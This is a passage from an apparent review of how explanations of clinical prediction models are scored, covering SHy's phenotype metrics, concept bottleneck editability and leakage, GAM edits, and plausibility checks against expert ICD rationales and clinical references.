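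Distinctness, the other score, is the number of distinct diagnosis–visit pairs in a patient's phenotypes divided by the total number of pairs, counting repeats, averaged over patients. The two phenotypes in the table contain six pairs in total. Both include kidney disease at visit 2, so only five pairs are distinct and the score is 5/6, or 0.83. A score of 1 means the phenotypes don't overlap. The lowest possible score, which occurs when all the phenotypes are identical, is 0.5 for two phenotypes and 0.2 for five, so scores are not comparable between models that extract different numbers of phenotypes.

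Because the measure counts pairs, it can also miss repetition. Phenotypes that listed diabetes at visit 1 and diabetes at visit 2 would get a perfect score, although a clinician would read the same diagnosis twice.

### SHy's scores

Yu and colleagues computed all three explanation scores on MIMIC-III. AdaCare, in the table below, is another model that gives every past diagnosis a weight.

| Model | Faithfulness | Complexity | Distinctness |
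|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 0.19 | 17.7 | – |
| AdaCare | 0.21 | 17.7 | – |
| Timeline | 0.25 | 17.7 | – |
| Dipole | 0.30 | – | – |
| SHy trained for accuracy alone | 0.08 | 103.6 | 0.23 |
| SHy without the overlap penalty | 0.11 | 98.0 | 0.24 |
| SHy | 0.59 | 10.2 | 0.77 |

The full model beats the four older ones on every score they share, but the comparison is uneven. SHy's faithfulness score correlates the weights of five phenotypes with the effects of removing them, while RETAIN's does the same for individual diagnoses. The score of 17.7 is also not very informative, because any model that weights every diagnosis gets a score equal to the length of the record. The Distinctness column has no entries for such models. The formula would give each of them a perfect 1, because each diagnosis–visit pair appears only once in a list of weights.

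The penalties slightly reduced accuracy on the larger dataset, MIMIC-IV, where Recall@20 was 43.4% for SHy trained for accuracy alone and 42.7% with all the penalties. On MIMIC-III, accuracy did not fall (37.9% without the penalties, 38.3% with them). Yu and colleagues suggest that the penalties prevent overfitting when data are scarce but limit the model when data are plentiful. They scored explanations only on MIMIC-III, so their results don't show how much the penalties improved explanations on MIMIC-IV.

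The scores also depend heavily on the overlap penalty. Removing it raised Complexity almost tenfold, which makes sense because it rewards one diagnosis per phenotype per visit. The average MIMIC-III patient has 2.66 visits, and the last is the one to predict. Five phenotypes with one diagnosis for each earlier visit would therefore contain about eight diagnoses, not far from SHy's 10.2. The low Complexity score thus results largely from the designers' choice of five phenotypes and this penalty, and is weaker evidence of how many diagnoses the predictions need. Phenotypes were extracted to show how a patient's illnesses combine, and a phenotype with two diagnoses shows little of that.

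Faithfulness fell as well, from 0.59 to 0.11. Yu and colleagues attribute this to nearly identical phenotypes receiving identical weights, which makes the correlation unstable. The three columns are therefore not independent evidence that SHy's explanations are good.

### Whether shorter explanations help the reader

Conciseness matters because people have limited time and attention, so experiments on readers are the natural test of it. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of the 367 who remained after exclusions, mostly for failing practice questions. Participants saw sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, a subject nobody knew beforehand. They had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check one, or work out whether it would change if one fact changed.

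Each extra line of rules slowed people by about a second, and each newly defined concept slowed them by about six seconds. Repeating the same conditions in more lines made no significant difference. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed.

Lage and colleagues also tried giving each new concept a name and its own line, which shortens the rules that use it. People took about 8 seconds longer with the meal rules and 13 seconds longer with the medicine rules than when the same concept was written into longer lines. The experiment used rules instead of diagnoses, but it suggests that counting diagnoses misses much of what slows a reader. SHy lists fewer diagnoses than RETAIN, but it sorts them into five groups, and the clinician has to work out what each group represents.

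*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. For each apartment, everyone saw the same predicted price. The experiments varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see its formula.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, even though following the model would have made their own estimates more accurate. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula were also less likely to correct an inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. An unplanned analysis found that people who saw the eight-feature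 formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. The researchers suspected information overload, and in the fourth experiment the difference in catching mistakes nearly vanished when a note pointed out the unusual apartments.

These results support short explanations for helping people understand the model, but not for improving their decisions. They also come from laypeople pricing apartments. Lage and colleagues cite a study closer to medicine, in which Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations from clinical decision support systems increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust. Yu and colleagues did not test whether clinicians understand five phenotypes faster or better than a list of weights.

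More recent work does not always treat length as part of quality. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a system to withhold predictions that come with poor explanations. In their tests on existing datasets, an explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. They treated length only as a matter of display, suggesting that human reviewers be shown just the top-ranked features to make their work easier. RETAIN's users could likewise display only its ten most heavily weighted diagnoses. This would match SHy's Complexity score without changing the model, so the comparison that matters is how well each list of ten reflects its model.

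### What a short explanation leaves out

Counting the diagnoses in an explanation does not show whether it is short because the model relied on little or because the explanation omits much of what the model relied on. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in neural networks that select part of a graph and predict from that part. They prove that, under idealized conditions such as perfect accuracy, common ways of training these networks favor the smallest part that still gives the same prediction, which they call a trivial explanation.

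Their argument also applies to a medical example. Suppose one model predicts heart failure if a patient had hypertension at any visit, and another only if the patient had it at every visit. Both models predict heart failure for a woman with hypertension at all three of her visits. For both, the shortest part of her record that still leads to this prediction is a single visit with hypertension. The two models would therefore have the same explanation, although their predictions would differ for a patient who had hypertension at only one of three visits.

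The short explanation is also unfaithful to the first model. It is sufficient but not necessary, so its faithfulness is zero under Azzolin and colleagues' measure, which combines the two requirements. The most faithful explanation would list hypertension at all three visits. Azzolin and colleagues show that, in general, faithful explanations can be as large as the entire input.

SHy also shares a weakness of attention weights, because message passing mixes information between diagnoses before the extractors choose the phenotypes. If the woman's phenotypes include diabetes at her first visit but leave out the sprained ankle from the same visit, the sprain has still altered the embedding of diabetes that SHy uses for its prediction. Penalizing the size of the phenotypes doesn't prevent this.

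### When overlap is medically right

Researchers who look for phenotypes across whole patient populations were dealing with overlap years before SHy. A common method arranges health records in a three-way table of patients, diagnoses and medications, and approximates the table as the sum of a few patterns. Each pattern, or phenotype, is a set of diagnoses and the medications that accompany them. Marble, an early method, produced short phenotypes that were too similar to each other. *Granite* (Henderson, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows an example in which a vague category of major symptoms and abnormalities appears in most of the phenotypes, and reports that medical experts criticized Marble for the similarity.

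*Rubik* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2015) had already addressed the problem with a penalty of the same mathematical form as SHy's. It produced at least 60% fewer overlapping phenotypes than Marble and 50% more medically meaningful phenotypes. The penalty can't explain all of the second result, because the method also used existing medical knowledge to guide the patterns.

Henderson and colleagues thought that a penalty of this kind went too far, since making phenotypes almost completely separate could smooth over finer medical distinctions. They measured the similarity of two phenotypes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical, and they penalized only the part above a threshold θ:

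penalty = max(0, cosine − θ)²

For example, two phenotypes that each contain three equally weighted diagnoses and share one of them have a cosine of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.35 there is no penalty, so the shared diagnosis can stay. With a threshold of zero, the method pushes toward complete separation, much as SHy's does. Users must choose the threshold and can set different ones for diagnoses and medications.

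Tolerating overlap makes medical sense because illnesses share causes and complications. Diabetes can damage the kidneys, eyes and nerves, so it may belong in several phenotypes of the same patient. In Yu and colleagues' case study, pneumonia appears both in a phenotype they interpret as hormonal problems caused by diabetes and in one they interpret as worsening respiratory health. In the table of the woman's two phenotypes, removing kidney disease from phenotype B would raise Distinctness from 0.83 to 1, but would also remove the link between her hypertension and her kidneys. If Lage and colleagues' results carry over, a repeated diagnosis would take the reader little extra time.

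Deciding which diagnoses belong together therefore takes medical knowledge as well as a formula. *PIVETed-Granite* (Henderson, Ho and colleagues, 2018), a later version of Granite, uses the medical literature indexed in PubMed to determine which items should not share a phenotype. Distinctness uses no medical knowledge, so the score drops by the same amount whether a repetition is needless or medically justified.

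## Editability: scoring an explanation by what a clinician can change

A clinician may see that an explanation is wrong. Suppose SHy's groups of diagnoses for the woman with kidney disease leave out hypertension at her second visit, but her clinician knows she still had it. Because SHy computes its prediction from these groups, the clinician can add hypertension and get a new prediction. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage over models that only attach weights to past diagnoses. Changing a SHAP value, for example, has no effect on the model.

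In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) argue for letting doctors edit the facts behind a prediction and leaving the calculation to the model. Doctors could overrule the prediction instead, but it is easier to know that a patient has hypertension than to know how much it should raise her risk of heart failure alongside her other illnesses.

A clinician can also correct the record and run the model again, which works with any model. This weakens the case for editable explanations in diagnosis prediction, since most of what the explanations contain comes straight from the record. The case is stronger for x-rays, where a radiologist can see that the model has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur but can't sensibly fix the pixels. Much of the evidence on editing therefore comes from images.

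### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design with two stages:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, uses the input x to predict a list of concepts ĉ, named properties that a person can check. The second stage, f, predicts the outcome ŷ from the concepts alone. One such model grades arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. Its first stage scores ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and its second stage turns those scores into a grade. Training it requires x-rays that radiologists have assessed for all ten features. Its typical error was 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so predicting from concepts alone did not reduce accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, predicting from concepts raised the error rate from 17.5% to 19.9%.

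The standard test of editability simulates an expert correcting the model's concepts. Researchers replace one predicted concept with its true value and recompute the outcome, then repeat this with two concepts, then three, and so on. Plotting the error against the number of corrected concepts gives an intervention curve, which should fall. For the knee x-rays, two corrections reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

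The curve's shape depends on the training method. When Koh and colleagues trained the second stage on true concept values, the model had the lowest error of any version once all ten concepts were correct, but slightly higher error than the others with no corrections. When they trained both stages together and gave too little weight to concept accuracy, corrections slightly increased the error, so a model can predict well and still get worse when an expert corrects it.

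These curves are optimistic because they assume experts never make mistakes. They also continue until every concept is correct, which a busy clinician is unlikely to manage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tests such models on synthetic data, limits the number of corrections per case.

An edit also changes only a value in the model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the patient changed. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can improve the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis. Similarly, if a clinician deletes hypertension from an explanation and the heart failure score falls, that doesn't show what treating hypertension would do.

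### SHy's editing case

Yu and colleagues describe SHy as a concept bottleneck model, but its phenotypes, unlike bone spurs, have no names, and nobody has labeled the correct phenotypes for each patient. Researchers therefore can't draw an intervention curve by filling in true values. The evidence that SHy is editable comes instead from a case study of a 53-year-old woman with three past visits.

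SHy correctly predicted seven of the nine diagnoses at her next visit, including a urinary tract infection, although her record showed no earlier urinary problems. It missed corticoadrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands produce too little of certain hormones. A clinician noticed that none of the five phenotypes included this diagnosis at the third visit. Rheumatoid arthritis is an autoimmune disease and could be a major cause of the condition, so the clinician added corticoadrenal insufficiency at the third visit to phenotype 5, which Yu and colleagues had linked to immune damage in the bones and joints. SHy then recalculated the phenotype weights and scores and correctly predicted the condition.

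The case shows that the model responds to an edit, even in the phenotype that originally had the lowest weight. But one case can't show whether edits help on average, which would require also counting the edits that made predictions worse. The clinician added the same diagnosis that SHy then predicted, and a diagnosis recorded at one visit often recurs at the next, so a model that mostly repeated past diagnoses could have passed this test too. The clinician also seems to have known the answer, because the edit began with a diagnosis that SHy had missed. In practice, nobody knows which predictions are wrong until the next visit.

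### What a score for editability could measure

Yu and colleagues report no number for editability. A score could measure whether the prediction changes after an edit, whether it changes in the direction the edit implies, or whether edits make predictions more accurate for patients held out from training.

Movement is the easiest to measure, but it means little. SHy's scores for all the diagnosis codes add up to 1, so any edit that raises one must lower at least one other. A model that reacted erratically to every edit would do well on this measure.

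Measuring direction requires somebody to say beforehand which way the prediction should go. Adding hypertension should raise the heart failure score, and a researcher could report how often it does. The correct effect of adding a urinary infection is less obvious, and experts might disagree about it.

For accuracy, Laguna and colleagues propose a measure that they call intervenability:

Intervenability = E[L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y)]

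Here y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the original prediction, ŷ′ is the prediction after the edit, L is the loss (a measure of error), and E is the average over patients and edits. A positive result means that edits help. Suppose adding hypertension raises the woman's predicted probability of heart failure from 0.40 to 0.55. If she develops heart failure, the log loss falls from 0.92 to 0.60, a gain of 0.32. If she does not, it rises from 0.51 to 0.80, a gain of −0.29. The measure averages over many patients because the result for any one of them depends heavily on luck.

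An average can still hide harm to some patients. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026), an audit of concept corrections in medical imaging, uses expert annotations to measure harm and useful gain separately on the same corrections. Reporting harm alone would favor a model that barely responds to corrections, since correcting it would do little harm even though it would also bring little benefit.

Laguna and colleagues also showed that a black-box network can be made editable. They train a small probe model to read concepts from the network's internal activations. When a doctor changes a concept, they search for activations that are close to the original ones but match the doctor's change, and the network completes its prediction from those activations. On chest x-rays, such edits did not help an ordinary network. After further training that rewarded useful responses to edits, they helped more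 than they did in a concept bottleneck model. Editability therefore depends on training as well as design, and a bottleneck design does not guarantee it.

### Concept leakage

Corrections can make predictions worse if the predicted concepts contain extra information about the outcome, a problem known as concept leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that tells cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail." Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts should be useless. But if the first stage gives cats a slightly higher probability for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse, the second stage can tell them apart by comparing the two numbers. A person who correctly sets fur to 1 erases the signal the model was using.

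*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five," on data that contained no fours or fives. It should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The probability the model assigns to a 9 being a four depends on the digit's shape, and shape helps to distinguish odd digits from even ones. The first stage was trained without the odd-or-even task, so leakage can occur even when the two stages are trained separately.

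Havasi and colleagues found the same problem in hospital records. Their models used vital signs from 17,289 MIMIC-III patients to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds points for abnormalities such as severe fever or low blood pressure. The researchers derived 22 such abnormalities from the vital signs and used them as the concepts.

Before any corrections, a two-stage model that was trained jointly and passed concept probabilities to its second stage got the score right 48.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a model that passed only yes-or-no concepts. As the researchers filled in the true concepts, the probability model got worse and the yes-or-no model improved. The probability model still made mistakes when every concept was correct, even though the score depends only on the points for those concepts. The researchers simulated these corrections without errors, but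 clinicians' edits would presumably contain some.

Yes-or-no concepts are the simplest repair, but they lose useful information. Havasi and colleagues recovered some of it by predicting the concepts one after another, so that the model can learn, for example, that a patient cannot have both mild and severe fever. This raised accuracy on the warning score to 48.5%, and corrections remained effective. To handle incomplete lists of concepts, they added a side channel of unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. Corrections still worked, but a clinician cannot tell what these extra concepts mean. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing a model with such a side channel to rely on its named concepts alone can make its predictions much worse.

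Other attempts to prevent leakage have had mixed results. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage persisted despite separate training of the two stages, extra unlabeled concepts, and a method that removes correlations between concepts. Even yes-or-no concepts can leak when there are enough of them, because together they can reveal a lot about the input. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on information during training and reports that accuracy then rose steadily with each group of corrected concepts.

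Researchers can also check for leakage without an expert. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the outcome and adds the others one at a time. At each step, it compares how well a simple classifier predicts the outcome from the model's concept values and from the true values. If the classifier does better with the model's values, the concepts are leaking.

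SHy either keeps a diagnosis or drops it entirely, which should prevent leakage through probabilities. However, because of message passing, other information besides the edited phenotype also affects the new prediction.

### Whether people make the corrections

Unlike simulated experts, real users do not correct every error they are asked to correct. Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 members of the public for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). Participants judged whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. One group in each experiment could edit the six concepts behind the model's suggestion, and about a third of those participants never did.

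In the sparrow task, participants who could edit concepts changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. With emails, where the concepts were vaguer, they changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones. Participants were 88% accurate on sparrow photographs where they had made an edit and 79% accurate on the others, but editing made no significant difference with emails. Participants chose when to edit, so the sparrow result may partly reflect which photographs were edited and who edited them. Clinicians know more about their subject than these participants knew about sparrows, but an intervention curve that assumes clinicians will correct every wrong concept is still likely to overstate the benefit.

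### Editing additive models

With an additive model, a clinician can edit the whole model. These models calculate a patient's risk by adding up a separate contribution from each feature:

risk score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that shows how the risk changes with one feature, such as age. The curves are both the explanation and the model, so redrawing one changes the predictions exactly as shown. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a tool for redrawing these curves on screen. Two physicians on the team used it to revise models for sepsis and pneumonia.

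The sepsis model, which used data from 26,564 children, predicted a slightly lower risk at 103–104°F than just below that range. The team suspected that this reflected the timing of treatment, and the physician flattened the dip so that the model would not make feverish children look healthier than they were. The pneumonia model's predicted risk of death dropped sharply for patients over 100. The team raised it to match the risk for slightly younger patients, which reduced overall accuracy by 0.0004. Of the 28 patients affected, two who had survived were then wrongly classed as likely to die. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

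Edits like these apply to every future patient, while the edit to SHy's phenotype applied to one, so a bad edit can do more damage. One of seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted. But a single edit can also be tested on thousands of patients.

A good edit can lower a model's accuracy on held-out patients, though. The pneumonia model also predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with asthma, probably because doctors had treated them sooner and more intensively. The team removed this effect because a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent those patients home. But held-out patients from the same hospitals would have received the same early care, so the safer model could look less accurate on them. Diagnosis prediction has a similar problem because its target is the set of diagnoses that doctors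 record. A clinician who adds an unrecorded illness to a phenotype may be right about the patient, yet lower the model's score if doctors don't record the illness at the next visit either.

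## Plausibility: scoring an explanation against clinicians' evidence and medical knowledge

Plausibility scores how well an explanation agrees with the evidence clinicians would cite, or with medical knowledge in general. Clinicians already make this kind of judgment when they correct an explanation.

Clinicians will judge explanations by their plausibility whatever researchers do, because they know medicine and can't see inside the model. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* that knowing which features drove a prediction lets clinicians compare it with their own judgment, which matters most when the prediction and their judgment disagree.

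An explanation that includes irrelevant findings may also expose a faulty model. If the explanation of the woman's heart failure score put most of the weight on her sprained ankle, her clinician would have good reason to distrust the score, since the model might have picked up a quirk in how one hospital codes injuries. An explanation that accurately showed this weight would do well on faithfulness, so a faithfulness score alone would not reveal the problem.

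### Counting shared evidence

When a model works from text, experts can highlight the passages they regard as evidence, and researchers can count the overlap with the passages the model highlights. Each continuous highlighted passage is called a span. Precision is the share of the model's spans that the experts also marked, and recall is the share of the experts' spans that the model found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

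F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an expert looking for evidence of diabetes in a note marks "type 2 diabetes" and "metformin 500 mg." A model highlights "diabetes," "metformin 500 mg" and "sprained ankle." Only "metformin 500 mg" matches exactly, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. Counting single words instead gives the model some credit for "diabetes." Four of its six words are among the six the expert marked, so F1 rises to 0.67.

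Both counts also have a looser, position-independent version, which accepts the right words from anywhere in the note. If a doctor mentioned metformin twice and the expert marked only the first mention, a model that highlighted the second would fail the exact version but pass the looser one.

### Evidence for codes already assigned

Researchers have developed this kind of scoring most for ICD coding. After a patient goes home, trained coders read the discharge summary, a doctor's account of the stay, and assign the codes it supports. Models can also do this. The evidence for each code should be somewhere in the summary, so experts can mark it.

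Two public datasets contain such marks. The first, MDACE, came out in 2023. Li, Schlegel and colleagues were dissatisfied with it, so they introduced the second, RD-IV-10, in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025).

| | MDACE | RD-IV-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the notes | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
| Documents | 363 | 150 |
| Marked spans per document | 13.8 | 35.9 |
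| Average words per span | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Codes with marked evidence, per document | 11.5 of 17.1 | 14.8 of 16.2 |

MDACE usually marks one piece of evidence per code. In one summary with the code for long-term use of antiplatelet drugs, it marks "plavix 75 mg" but not the aspirin on the same list. A model that highlighted the aspirin would lose precision, even though a coder would accept it as evidence. The evidence in MDACE was also marked for ICD-10 codes, which were then converted to ICD-9, the version that MIMIC-III uses. The conversion is inexact, and six of the 50 most frequent codes in the usual MIMIC-III data do not appear in MDACE.

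RD-IV-10 has more marks, but some of them are doubtful. Li and colleagues list aspirin and Plavix among the evidence marked for the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, but these are antiplatelet drugs and have their own codes.

One annotator with a medical background marked all 150 summaries, and another marked some of the codes in 13 of them. The F1 between the two was 32% for spans and 53% for words. Some span mismatches were trivial, such as one where both annotators marked "MRSA UTI" but one apparently included a trailing space. The second annotator also marked more text, including about 80% of the words the first had marked, while the first had marked only 44% of the second's. The sample is small, but it suggests that experts differ a good deal over how much evidence to mark.

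### How close models come to the experts

Li and colleagues then compared highlights from several sources with the experts' marks. Three sources were coding models, CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, which compute separate attention weights for each code. Their highlights were the 200 tokens (words or parts of words) with the most weight. Another source was a dictionary that links phrases such as "T2DM" to the code for type 2 diabetes. The rest were general-purpose language models, since superseded, which received a summary and a code and had to list the passages related to that code.

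The table shows F1 against the expert marks in 64 summaries. For comparison, the top row shows the agreement between the two annotators on their smaller sample.

| Source of the highlights | Exact spans | Exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 31.6% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2-Flash | 21.6% | 30.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 18.6% | 27.8% |
| Dictionary | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| LAAT attention | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| PLM-ICD attention | 0.5% | 4.3% |
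| CAML attention | 0.1% | 3.1% |

The cutoff partly explains attention's low scores. Experts marked about 13 words per code, so if a model highlights 200, most will be words the experts didn't mark. Even if PLM-ICD had highlighted every word the experts marked, its F1 would have been only about 13%. But its actual F1 was a third of that, and when Li and colleagues cut the highlights to 50 words in a related experiment, F1 was still under 10%. In one summary, they describe PLM-ICD's highlights as randomly distributed.

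Gemini 2-Flash's highlights matched the experts' most closely. It found about half of the words the experts had marked, but they had not marked four out of five of the words it highlighted. Adding five expert-marked examples to the prompt improved agreement greatly, doubling F1 for exact words from 27% to 54% for hypertension.

However, Gemini's highlights, the most plausible in the study, did not explain any model's prediction. Gemini had not assigned the codes but was given each one and looked for text to support it. Its highlights therefore show why a coder might assign a code, but not why PLM-ICD did.

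Li and colleagues tested the faithfulness of the three coding models separately, using versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness based on the precision of the models' top-ranked codes. PLM-ICD lost 10% of its performance on the 50 most frequent codes and 25% on the full set when given only its 200 highest-weighted words, which make up 11–16% of a summary. LAAT did about as well on this test, and CAML did worse. Removing the highlighted words reduced LAAT's performance the most, while PLM-ICD lost less, in some cases less than CAML.

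Li and colleagues think PLM-ICD, which builds on a language model already trained on medical text, is better at extracting information from the text that the test leaves in. A summary may also state a diagnosis several times (one mentions hypertension in at least four places), so a model can often recover a code from the remaining text.

### Training models to be plausible

Because Gemini's highlights resembled the experts', Li and colleagues used them to train coding models. In one approach, they added a penalty to PLM-ICD's training that grows as its attention weights depart from Gemini's highlights:

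total loss = coding loss + highlight loss

With 50-word highlights, this raised the F1 for exact words from 9.5% to 10.6%, while the F1 for codes fell from 73.4% to 73.3%. The other approach was a model trained on 5,000 summaries to tag phrases directly with the codes they support. It matched the experts' spans better than Gemini did (26.5% against 18.2%) but matched their words less well (21.8% against 29.4%). It also assigned codes less accurately than PLM-ICD, with an F1 of 53.5% against 61.1% when every code counted equally.

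Li and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accurate coding and plausible highlights. The tagging model's results support this, but the evidence from the first approach is weak, because a drop of 0.1 points in models trained with a single random seed could easily be noise.

### Why this does not carry over to forecasting

A discharge summary contains the evidence for codes that coders have already assigned, although the annotators found no support for some codes, most often a history of smoking. A diagnosis prediction model forecasts codes for a future visit, and no expert can mark the right evidence for a diagnosis that does not yet exist. A cardiologist could say that kidney disease and hypertension raise the woman's risk of heart failure, but that is general knowledge about patients like her and would be equally true if she never developed heart failure.

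Waiting for the next visit solves only part of the problem. If the patient develops heart failure, the cardiologist can look back and judge which earlier illnesses contributed. But most of the twenty diagnoses a model lists do not appear at the next visit, so they have no causes to judge. The illnesses that caused a diagnosis can also differ from the best evidence for predicting it. For example, a previous hospital stay for heart failure is an excellent reason to expect another, but it may not be the cause.

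A high plausibility score in ICD coding is therefore no evidence that the same method would explain forecasts well. Forecasting researchers have had to find other references to compare explanations with.

### Lists of validated events

Huang and colleagues, who explain a large health-record model by running SHAP on a smaller imitation of it, compare the result with a list of events that medical research has linked to the outcome. They used two tasks, predicting a hospital stay of at least seven days and predicting transfer to intensive care. For transfer, the list consists of the vital signs in an established early warning score, such as heart rate, temperature and systolic blood pressure. Their score is a ratio:

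R = (number of influential events on the list) / (number of all influential events)

Here an influential event is one identified as important using SHAP, and R is the share of these events, counted across all patients, that are on the list. For long stays, 2,257 of 7,296 influential events were on the list (R = 0.31), and for transfers, 1,985 of 7,305 were (R = 0.27). Huang and colleagues regard this as good alignment with clinical knowledge, although about 70% of the influential events were not on the list.

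The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what score random selection would give. Nurses record vital signs many times a day, and if these made up 30% of an average record, events picked at random would score 0.30 too. The ratio also doesn't account for how much importance SHAP gives each event, so a heart rate reading that barely affected the prediction counts as much as one that determined it.

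The list also affects R. The early warning score uses systolic but not diastolic blood pressure. Diastolic pressure was among the five most frequent influential events for transfers, and adding it to the list would raise R from 0.27 to 0.31 without changing the explanations. Since SHAP explains the imitation, R could also be high because the imitation relies on sensible events, even if the original model relies on others.

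### Organ-failure scores

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the SOFA score as what they call soft ground truth. Intensive care doctors routinely use SOFA to grade how badly a patient's organs are failing. Yeo, Kang and colleagues checked whether explanations gave the most importance to measurements that indicate severe organ failure, using records of the first 48 hours of intensive care from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

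The result is an AUROC, which here is the chance that an explanation ranks a severe measurement above one that is not severe. Random explanations score 0.50. The best result for any method on any of five neural networks was about 0.63, averaged over predictions of death, readmission and a long stay.

These low scores may be due more to the reference than to the explanations. Yeo and colleagues' own method scored 0.76 for death alone on one of the networks, but averaged 0.59 across the three tasks. SOFA measures organ failure, which is an obvious reason to expect death, but a patient may return to hospital for many reasons that SOFA does not cover. Yeo and colleagues call it a coarse proxy.

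They also measured faithfulness, by replacing the most important measurements and seeing how much the prediction changed. The most plausible method was also the most faithful on only one of the five networks. On two others, the most plausible method was WinIT, which scores a measurement by how much the prediction shifts when that measurement is missing. WinIT's faithfulness was less than half that of the most faithful method (0.030 against 0.076 on one network, and 0.032 against 0.071 on the other).

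### Recorded triggers

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues compared explanations with recorded alert triggers, a reference that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Their model predicted whether a patient on an ordinary ward in a Brisbane hospital would set off a red-flag alert in the next eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which measurement set off each alert, such as blood pressure, pulse or oxygen saturation. For every alert the model correctly predicted, the researchers checked whether the most important feature matched the recorded trigger. A related feature, such as the lowest recent oxygen saturation, also counted as a match.

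| Model and explanation method | Top feature matched the trigger |
|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, SHAP | 48% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% |
| Neural network, Deep Taylor Decomposition | 73% |

(Deep Taylor Decomposition divides a prediction among the inputs by passing it back through the network's layers.) In many of the failures, the top feature was the patient's length of stay, which cannot trigger an alert. Without these cases, 75–80% of the top features matched for all three combinations, but this excluded 37% of the cases for the decision trees. If the trees relied on length of stay, those explanations were faithful, and excluding them inflates the method's score.

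A trigger is also the measurement that crossed a threshold, which may not be the one that gave early warning. If a model correctly predicted a fall in oxygen saturation from a rise in breathing rate, its explanation would count as a failure because the trigger was oxygen saturation.

For diagnosis prediction, the larger difficulty is that this test requires a recorded cause. Brankovic and colleagues excluded their second model, which predicted whether children would return to hospital within 30 days, because the records gave no cause for readmission. ICD codes likewise show that a patient had heart failure at the third visit, but not which earlier illness led to it.

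For the readmission task, a companion paper, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues), compared explanations with predictors that senior health administrators had suggested, such as age and the number of earlier visits. SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition each had at least three of these predictors among their top five features. Logistic regression, a simple model that clinicians tend to trust, had only one, and two of its top five were the number of earlier inpatient stays and the square of that number. Its explanation matched the experts' suggestions least, even though it came directly from the model's own coefficients, which anyone can read.

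### When an explanation surprises a clinician

The main objection to scoring plausibility is that a plausible explanation may be unfaithful and a surprising one may be true. WinIT's results and Gemini's highlights show that the first happens in practice. The alert model provides a likely example of the second. One of its most important features was the number of vital signs staff had recorded. This number is useful because staff check patients more often when they are worried about them, but it looks irrelevant because taking measurements doesn't make anyone ill. An explanation that accurately reported it would therefore lose marks when scored against medical evidence.

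Defenders of plausibility can reply that disagreement is still useful, because an odd explanation gives a clinician a reason to look more closely at the patient, the record and the model. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues subtitled a later version of their study, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), "Untrustworthy but could be useful." They suggest that an explanation can help a clinician who knows little about a patient even if it is right only half the time. A clinician who is already confident would have to weigh a conflicting explanation like an alternative diagnosis.

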